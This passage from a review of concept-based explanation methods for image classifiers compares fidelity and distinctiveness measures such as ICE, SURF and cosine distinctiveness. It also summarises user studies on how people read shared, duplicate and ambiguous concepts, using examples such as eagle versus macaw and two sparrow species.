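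The table may also contain an error. The rows for macaw and tiger cat have identical Faith scores and margins for all six models, and five of their six counts of contrasting concepts also match. The sixth, for ResNet18, is 21 for the macaw and 20 for the tiger cat. Two unrelated classes are very unlikely to match so closely. Akpudo and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the count is better treated as a reason to look for duplicates than as an estimate of how many there are.

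### High fidelity with random weights

A concept explanation shows concept scores and weights, but ICE measures fidelity without using the weights. It rebuilds the activations and passes them through the classifier's own last layer. TraNCE's Faith score works the same way. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that such measures have made recent methods look more faithful than they are.

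They set three requirements for a fidelity measure. The calculation from explanation to prediction should be simple, since the reader has to follow it mentally. It should use everything in the explanation, including the weights. And it should count errors for all classes, not just the predicted or true one. Their own measure, SURF, rebuilds each logit by adding up the contributions that the reader sees:

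rebuilt logit = sum over concepts of concept score × concept weight

SURF then reports two errors. One is the average difference between original and rebuilt logits over all classes. The other compares probabilities:

probability error = ½ × sum over classes of |original probability − rebuilt probability|

The probability error is 0 if the probabilities match and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the example without the white head, eagle's probability would fall from 83% to 65%, an error of 0.19, even though the predicted label would still be correct.

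Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose quality they already knew. They took a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of images of 101 kinds of object, and used the weights of its last layer as a perfect explanation. They then replaced the concept weights with random numbers, and finally the concept vectors too.

| Explanation | Label agreement, ICE's measure | Label agreement, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
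|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random weights | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random weights and vectors | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure still gave a perfect result when the weights were random, so ranking the concepts in an arbitrary order would not lower the score. SURF's probability error rose sharply, but its label agreement hardly changed. Label agreement is evidently a poor test of an explanation, even when the calculation includes the weights. Agreement might have fallen further with similar species, because a small error can reverse the order of two classes with close scores.

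Another measure, from a method called ConceptSHAP, did worse. It trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. One version of the measure scored the perfect explanation at 9% label agreement and the completely random one at 97.6%.

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven extraction methods on the same objects, with five concepts per class. ICE predicted the classifier's label in 98.9% of cases but had a probability error of 0.628. CRAFT predicted the label in 90.6% of cases and had a probability error of 0.878. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195, and predicted the label in 99.2% of cases.

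They attribute much of the error to extracting concepts from one class at a time, because such concepts describe photographs of other classes poorly. The sparse autoencoder learned the same total number of concepts, 505, from all classes together. Its lower error supports Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' objection to assuming that concepts belong to a single class. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ICE, which Zhang and colleagues designed to explain one class's logit, but contrasting two classes requires both logits.

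Adding concepts didn't reliably help either. ICE's own fidelity score improved steadily up to 50 concepts per class, but its SURF score improved only marginally or got worse. The same was true of CRAFT. Some of the apparent benefit of adding concepts may therefore come from measuring only the true class.

Kumar and Ahuja also criticise tests that delete a concept and measure how far the prediction falls. Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind or remove parts of other concepts. It can also create activations unlike those of any real photograph, and the network's response to these may mean little. These objections apply to the tests of contrastive rankings by Visser and colleagues, who also removed random concepts for comparison. That comparison helps but doesn't solve the problem.

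SURF adds a check that an explanation still contains the evidence separating two classes. It works only on a classifier's last layer, can't detect duplicate concepts, and doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. An accurate explanation that ranks feathers first for both eagle and macaw would have a SURF error of zero.

### Distance between concept vectors

A more direct way to look for duplicates is to compare the concept vectors themselves. In August 2026, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, defined the distinctiveness of two concepts as

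distinctiveness = 1 − cosine similarity of their vectors

Distinctiveness is 0 for two identical vectors and 1 for two at right angles. This score differs from the distinctiveness score of Zhu and colleagues, which measures whether prototypes mark different places in an image.

Amjad and colleagues trained ResNet50 and VGG-16 on the 20 most common labels in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which one photograph can have several labels. For each network, they compared a well-trained version with a poorly trained one, using concepts from CRAFT. These are their results for the label "person":

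| Network | Distinctiveness | Confusion with other labels | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, better version | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| ResNet50, worse version | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16, better version | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16, worse version | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

They conclude that higher distinctiveness reduces confusion. Confusion is indeed lower in the rows where distinctiveness is higher, but the better versions differ from the worse ones in every respect, and better training could have improved both measures. Testing the conclusion would require changing distinctiveness while keeping the rest of the training the same.

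The concept error depends on Amjad and colleagues' subjective judgment of which concepts belonged to a person and which to the surroundings, and they recommend a study with more people. Elsewhere, they report a concept error of 0.73 for "person" in the better ResNet50, possibly for the other explanation method they tested.

The results may not apply to similar classes. People and cars don't look alike, and the networks probably confused them partly because they often appear in the same photograph. In fine-grained classification, classes are confused because they look alike. In the sparrow example, the vectors for streaked and plain plumage have a distinctiveness of only 0.1, although this difference in plumage determines the species. A classifier might need some concepts whose vectors are close together.

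An average over all pairs would also hide duplicates. A list of 32 concepts has 496 pairs, so if two concepts are exact copies and all the other pairs are at right angles, the average distinctiveness is still 0.998. Reporting each concept's distance to its nearest neighbour would reveal the copies. The definition of distinctiveness covers only a single pair, and Amjad and colleagues don't explain how they combined the pairs into one value for "person".

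Cosine distinctiveness can also compare the eagle's concepts with the macaw's, because both sets of vectors describe the same activations. A value near 0 would show that the two classes share the concept "feathers", but not whether that concept favours one bird over the other.

### Checking concepts against the photograph

None of the scores so far depends on what a photograph shows. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett proposed three measures that compare named concepts with human annotations. They tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which obtains a vector for each named attribute from example photographs. The model used ResNet-18 and 112 attributes from CUB.

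The existence measure is the share of the concepts contributing most to a prediction that the annotations list as present. The most important concept was present in 49.3% of test photographs, and in 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly. For example, the most important concept for an American redstart, a small songbird, was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

An explanation can list a concept that is absent from the photograph even when the model has read the photograph correctly. If the score for "white throat" and its weight for redstart are both negative, their product is positive, so the absence of a white throat counts as evidence for a redstart. The explanation would be correct if it said "no white throat". This may partly explain why, when Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 84.3% of photographs. The existence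 measure doesn't distinguish this kind of misleading wording from a misread photograph.

The location measure checks whether a concept's heatmap includes the centre of the body part the concept names. Aysel and colleagues could apply it to 89 of the attributes. For the most important concept, the strongest twelfth of the heatmap included the right point in 13.3% of cases, and the strongest half included it in 59.0%. Regions of the same sizes placed at random would include it in about 8% and 50% of cases, so the heatmaps did only slightly better than chance. One heatmap for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body.

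The global importance measure uses cosine similarity to compare a concept's weights for the 200 species with the annotations. Values near 1 are supposed to be good, and "black eye" had −0.63. But this measure can penalise weights that have no effect on the prediction. Adding 5 to the weight of "black eye" for every species would shift all the logits for a photograph by the same amount, leaving the probabilities unchanged. Yet the similarity could change from strongly negative to strongly positive, because most species in CUB have black eyes.

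Aysel and colleagues describe their measures as sanity checks that don't show how useful an explanation is. The existence and location measures can expose a concept whose name doesn't match what the network detects, which is one form of ambiguity. They don't compare concepts with one another, so they can't detect duplicates. They also require names and annotations, which the concepts from ICE and TraNCE don't have.

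### Which scores detect which failures

The table treats a shared concept as a failure only if it leaves the reader without the evidence that separates the classes.

| Score | Shared concept | Duplicate concepts | Ambiguous concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error for the true class (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Label agreement (Zhang and colleagues) | Only if lost evidence changes the label | No | No |
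| Faith (Akpudo and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Probability error over all classes (Kumar and Ahuja) | Only if the explanation loses evidence that separates the classes | No | No |
| Contribution to the gap (Visser and colleagues) | Yes, for the chosen rival | No | No |
| Cosine distinctiveness (Amjad and colleagues) | Finds similar vectors in two lists, but not their effect on the gap | Yes, if the vectors are close and the score isn't an average | No |
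| Location-based distinctiveness (Zhu and colleagues) | No | Only if the copies mark the same place | No |
| C²-score (Parchami-Araghi and colleagues) | No | No | Detects dissimilar regions, but not a colour and a shape that always occur together |
| Existence and location (Aysel and colleagues) | No | No | Detects some wrong names, if annotations exist |

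## How people read these explanations

None of these scores measures what a reader concludes from an explanation. Even a list that describes the classifier correctly can leave a reader with a false belief about it. Each of the three failures makes a different false belief more likely.

The likely mistake with a shared concept is to think it explains why the classifier chose one class over its rival. A reader who sees feathers at the top of the eagle's list might expect the classifier to waver between eagle and macaw if the feathers were hard to see, although hiding them in the invented photograph changed nothing. Researchers have tested for this mistake only indirectly, by asking people to choose among explanations for rival classes. People often did poorly, but that doesn't show what they took a shared concept to mean.

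A reader may count duplicates of one feature as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a white head triples the odds of eagle over macaw. A reader who starts from even odds should then be 75% sure of eagle. But if the explanation lists "white head", "pale crown" and "bright face", and the reader treats them as independent, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96%. The main experiments with people did not test this effect, because they did not compare the same explanation with and without duplicates.

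A reader may settle on one meaning of an ambiguous concept and overlook the others. Someone who sees five birds with red beaks and black caps may decide the concept is the beak and wrongly expect a strong response to a red-beaked bird without a cap. There is more evidence for this mistake than for the mistakes people make with shared and duplicate concepts. People give the same concept different names, and they can be confident about a concept they have matched wrongly.

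### Naming and matching concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on 30 people. In one task, participants tried to identify which of six image segments didn't belong. They succeeded 99% of the time when the segments came from ACE, and 97% of the time when they came from a hand-labelled collection. Each ACE concept therefore looked coherent. This task would also expose duplicate concepts if the odd segment always came from another concept of the same class. CRAFT's version was closer to this design, and laypeople succeeded only 61% of the time.

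In the other task, participants first chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time and then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These readings lead to different expectations, since a photograph of someone from behind shows a person but no face.

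People can agree on a name for a prototype and still be wrong about what the network detects. Thirty people could all write "webbed feet" for the prototype that Nauta and colleagues found to depend mainly on hue, because the naming task compares people's answers with one another and doesn't check them against the network.

Zhang and colleagues set a harder task for ICE. They divided 157 people into nine groups, one for each combination of three classifiers and three extraction methods. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, beside five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five prototypes. They chose the concept that the region belonged to, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the average accuracy and the participants' average confidence:

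| Classifier and data | Non-negative factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% right, 77.7% confident | 66.3% right, 75.6% confident | 37.8% right, 78.3% confident |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 62.6% right, 69.3% confident | 44.8% right, 75.1% confident | 40.0% right, 76.0% confident |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% right, 79.5% confident | 78.6% right, 75.0% confident | 57.0% right, 61.1% confident |

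On CUB, people did about equally well with concepts from factorisation and clustering. They did worse with PCA's concepts and were also less confident. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts chose wrongly about six times in ten but were as confident as the other groups. Asking readers whether they understand a concept is therefore an unreliable way to find the ambiguous ones.

The conditions favoured high scores. Zhang and colleagues drew each photograph from the 10% that activated the concept most, and they excluded participants who scored below 20%. More importantly, all five candidates came from one class, so the eagle's feathers never appeared next to the macaw's. The 81.1% result shows that people can tell one species' concepts apart, but neither this study nor ACE's tested whether people can tell similar classes apart.

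The matching task does say something about duplicates, although Zhang and colleagues didn't design it for that. If every list of five contained two concepts that nobody could distinguish, a participant who recognised the other three perfectly would average

3/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 80%

The CUB result is slightly above this, so such pairs probably didn't occur in every list, but they could still account for many of the mistakes.

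### Whether people see the same resemblance

In a prototype network, a reader has to understand the prototype and see why a region of the new photograph matches it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested these two steps separately in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They had online workers judge six prototype networks and ACE on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

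Workers first judged whether a highlighted patch showed a part that identifies the subject. They accepted 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes, 65.5% of ProtoPNet's and 53.3% of ACE's concept images. They then compared prototypes with the regions the network had matched to them and judged whether the two showed the same thing. TesNet again did best, but workers accepted only 43.0% of its matches. They accepted 40.4% of ProtoPNet's and 31.7% of ProtoPool's.

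A reader can form a clear idea of a concept from its prototype and then fail to find it in the photograph. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a prototype network classifies a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the right class's prototypes than to other classes' prototypes, even if it isn't close to any of them. They trained a TesNet with a single prototype for each of seven classes, and it reached about 88% accuracy although its matches looked poor.

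*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found a similar mismatch on CUB. People rated how similar prototypes were to their matching regions, and for ProtoTree these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's own scores.

Agreement may be low because the network matches regions for no reason that a person could learn, or because it responds consistently to a property that the person hasn't considered, as with the prototype of webbed feet. Telling participants which property mattered and then repeating the ratings would help distinguish these cases.

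### Longer lists and repeated entries

Duplicate concepts make lists longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how longer lists hinder readers. Its 125 participants looked at photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and ticked the concepts they could see. The screen showed explanations for four classes, with scores that changed as they ticked. Participants also chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and another group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

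| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last column is the share of photographs for which a participant's ticks gave the network's class the highest score. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct ticks would give that result, so perfect recognition would have scored 100%. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore lowered the score by about 35 percentage points, whatever the length of the list. Concepts had almost no advantage over the example photographs, and adding more of them mostly made the task longer.

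When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. TraNCE used 32 concepts in its main examples, and ICE displays five.

The concepts in this experiment had distinct names, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat duplicates. But it suggests that if half of a list of 32 concepts repeats the other half, a reader may spend nearly twice as long on it as on a list of 16 and learn nothing more.

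Whether counting copies is a mistake depends partly on the question. ProtoPNet counts every copy in full, so counting them helps to predict its decision. In a later task, Davoodi and colleagues even told participants that the network takes into account how frequent a class's prototypes are. But it is a mistake to conclude that five neck prototypes are five different resemblances. In a factorisation, copies share one score, so counting entries also misrepresents the classifier.

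To test this, researchers could show one group "feathers: 6" and another two feather concepts with contributions of 3.6 and 2.4. If the second group were more confident in the prediction, or expected it to stay the same when the feathers were hidden, the duplicate concepts would have misled them.

### Choosing between rival classes

Studies that present explanations for several classes at once come closer to the problem of shared concepts. In HIVE, participants saw a bird photograph with explanations for four species and picked the species they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species' names, so that knowledge of birds wouldn't help, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. About 50 people took part in each test of each method:

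| Explanation | Picked the right species out of four | Believed a right prediction | Believed a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The first column covers photographs the network classified correctly. Explanations helped with these photographs, since all four results are above 25%, and Grad-CAM's is far above it.

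BagNet's result is the most relevant to shared evidence. BagNet collects evidence for each class from small regions of the photograph, shows it as a heatmap, and predicts the class with the largest total. To find the network's prediction, people only had to choose the most strongly coloured of four heatmaps, but when the network was right, they did so only 50.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look alike. They would if feathers coloured most of the bird for both eagle and macaw, because a difference between 7.8 and 6.2 is hard to judge by eye. But heatmaps don't name features, so a list of concepts might cause more confusion or less.

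When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM's explanations picked the right species 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They identified the network's prediction 53.6% of the time. An accurate explanation of a wrong prediction should point to the wrong class, so people can score low on finding the correct species even when the explanation is accurate.

Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for grouping prototypes by species and hiding how strongly each one matched, since the networks use this information. In their own test, participants saw a photograph with the ten most active prototypes in order of strength, each with a number for its class. They then guessed which class the network had chosen:

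| Network | Guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

ProtoPool is the only one of the five whose prototypes belong to several classes. Davoodi and colleagues listed the three main classes for each of its prototypes. They attribute its low score to this sharing and to the many prototypes it needs for a decision. This is the clearest sign in these studies that shared concepts make a decision harder to read.

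The other explanations were not necessarily nearly perfect, because if seven of ten prototypes carry the number 17, a participant can answer "17" without looking at the pictures. The test also favoured ProtoPool in one respect, because it included only photographs for which the top ten prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. On CUB, this was true of 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and using the top 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure to only 39%. People may therefore have struggled partly because ProtoPool spreads its evidence across many prototypes. Showing how much each prototype contributes to the two leading classes, with totals, would test whether shared prototypes are themselves hard to interpret or the display left out information readers needed.

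### Random classes and similar classes

The difficulty of such a test depends heavily on which classes people compare. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) used random classes. It explains an already trained classifier without photographs, because an image generator produces the prototypes. *ProDG* builds on *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the classifier's last activations by a matrix so that each channel responds as purely as possible to one feature. The final layer reverses the multiplication, so the predictions don't change.

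Participants compared an explanation that started from the network's most strongly activated classes with one that started from random classes, and chose the one that suited the photograph better. On ImageNet, they chose correctly 73% of the time with ProDG, 57% with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent, a prototype network. If there were only two options, as the description suggests, guessing would be correct 50% of the time. People therefore got useful information from ProDG's artificial prototypes.

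A random ImageNet class is seldom similar to the right one. For a photograph of an eagle, anyone would choose prototypes of feathers over prototypes of a fire engine, even though the feathers would suit a macaw just as well. Borycki and colleagues report lower accuracy on CUB and attribute it to the similarity of the classes. This fits the argument about shared concepts, because on CUB a random class is always another bird. The questionnaire included only three photographs from each dataset, so it is weak evidence either way.

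In the same questionnaire, participants ranked the methods by how well they reflected the network's decisions. ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), narrowly ahead of InfoDisent (1.95), and EPIC had the worst (2.20). The paper reports that the two smaller differences are significant and that the largest, between ProDG and EPIC, is not. A test that applies one threshold to all the differences can't give that result, so it is best to disregard the ranking.

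The comparison would be much stricter if the network's second choice replaced the random class, as in Pach and colleagues' test of LucidPPN. CRAFT's explanations helped people with images of huskies and wolves but not with images of two species of fox.

### Belief in wrong predictions

Someone who relies on a classifier also needs to know when it is wrong. In the HIVE study, people believed more than half of the wrong bird predictions, whichever type of explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, people's tendency to find support for what they have just been told.

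The wider the gap between the last two columns, the more strongly a person's approval indicates that a prediction is right. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. With ProtoPNet's explanations, people approve 73.2% of right predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones, so a prediction that someone has approved is right about 84% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the figure is 81%. Both figures are close to the original 80%, so reading the explanations hardly helps people filter out errors.

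Participants were somewhat less confident about wrong predictions than right ones. The difference was largest for ProtoPNet, where the average rating was 3.0 for right predictions and 2.4 for wrong ones, and only 0.1 for Grad-CAM and ProtoTree. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly after they saw their scores, and several said they had expected to do better. They still valued explanations, and on average would have switched to a classifier without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

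HIVE can't show how much of the misplaced belief came from the explanations, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the predictions were unnamed. Some of the belief might have come from people expecting the classifier to be good.

### Telling two sparrows apart

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included the missing comparison group and used similar classes. They asked 342 people to classify photographs as Le Conte's sparrow or Savannah sparrow. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's predicted species, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch the prediction update.

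Each participant classified ten photographs, two of which the model got wrong. Participants weren't told during the task whether their answers were right. All six concepts were clearly visible in every photograph, and Bogani and colleagues checked the labels by hand. This avoided a problem in CUB, where labels can describe parts that are hidden in the photograph.

| Help from the model | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
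|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Predicted species | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Species and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Species and concepts that people could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the rounded averages in the other columns and could be off by four or five points.

Both groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while the group that saw only the predicted species was not. This is the best evidence here that concept explanations can help people distinguish similar classes. However, the advantage of concepts over the predicted species alone was not significant, and it came from photographs the model had classified correctly.

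The last column suggests that people did worse than they would have alone when the model misled them, and that a fixed list of concepts didn't protect them. But Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on these photographs, and the pool contained only four of them, so the pattern may not hold for others. In a parallel experiment on fraudulent emails, a fixed list of concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who saw the model's concepts were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its prediction.

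Changing the concepts seems to have mattered more than seeing them. Participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they mostly corrected real errors. They classified 88% of photographs correctly when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. About a third of participants never changed a concept. The rest had an accuracy of 86%, significantly higher than when participants saw only the predicted species, and an accuracy of 65% on the model's errors.

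Those who used the feature may have been more careful to begin with, but Bogani and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because leaving out the passive participants made no such difference in the email experiment. The group that could change concepts was also more confident than the group working alone (a median of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Its active members were less inclined than people who saw only predictions to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Correcting a model's concepts may therefore teach users about its limits.

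Evidence from medical images is weaker. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people with dermatology expertise used a concept bottleneck model to classify images. Every participant could change the concepts, so it is impossible to tell whether the concepts, the changes or the predictions affected the results.

Of these studies, the sparrow experiment also comes closest to testing contrastive explanations. Bogani and colleagues chose three concepts that indicate one species and three that indicate the other, such as a striped chest and a white throat. No participant saw a concept that fits both sparrows, such as "feathers", so the experiment can't show whether a list of distinguishing concepts works better than one that starts with shared features.

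*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) describes materials that would suit that comparison. Its participants categorise 20 birds by reading only an explainer's descriptions. The five species share some features by design. Two are yellow and three have black wings, but each also has a unique mark, such as an orange bill or a red crest. "Yellow" alone leaves two species possible, while "orange bill" leaves one. Readers who were as sure of their answer after "yellow" as after "orange bill" would be treating a shared concept as if it identified a single species.
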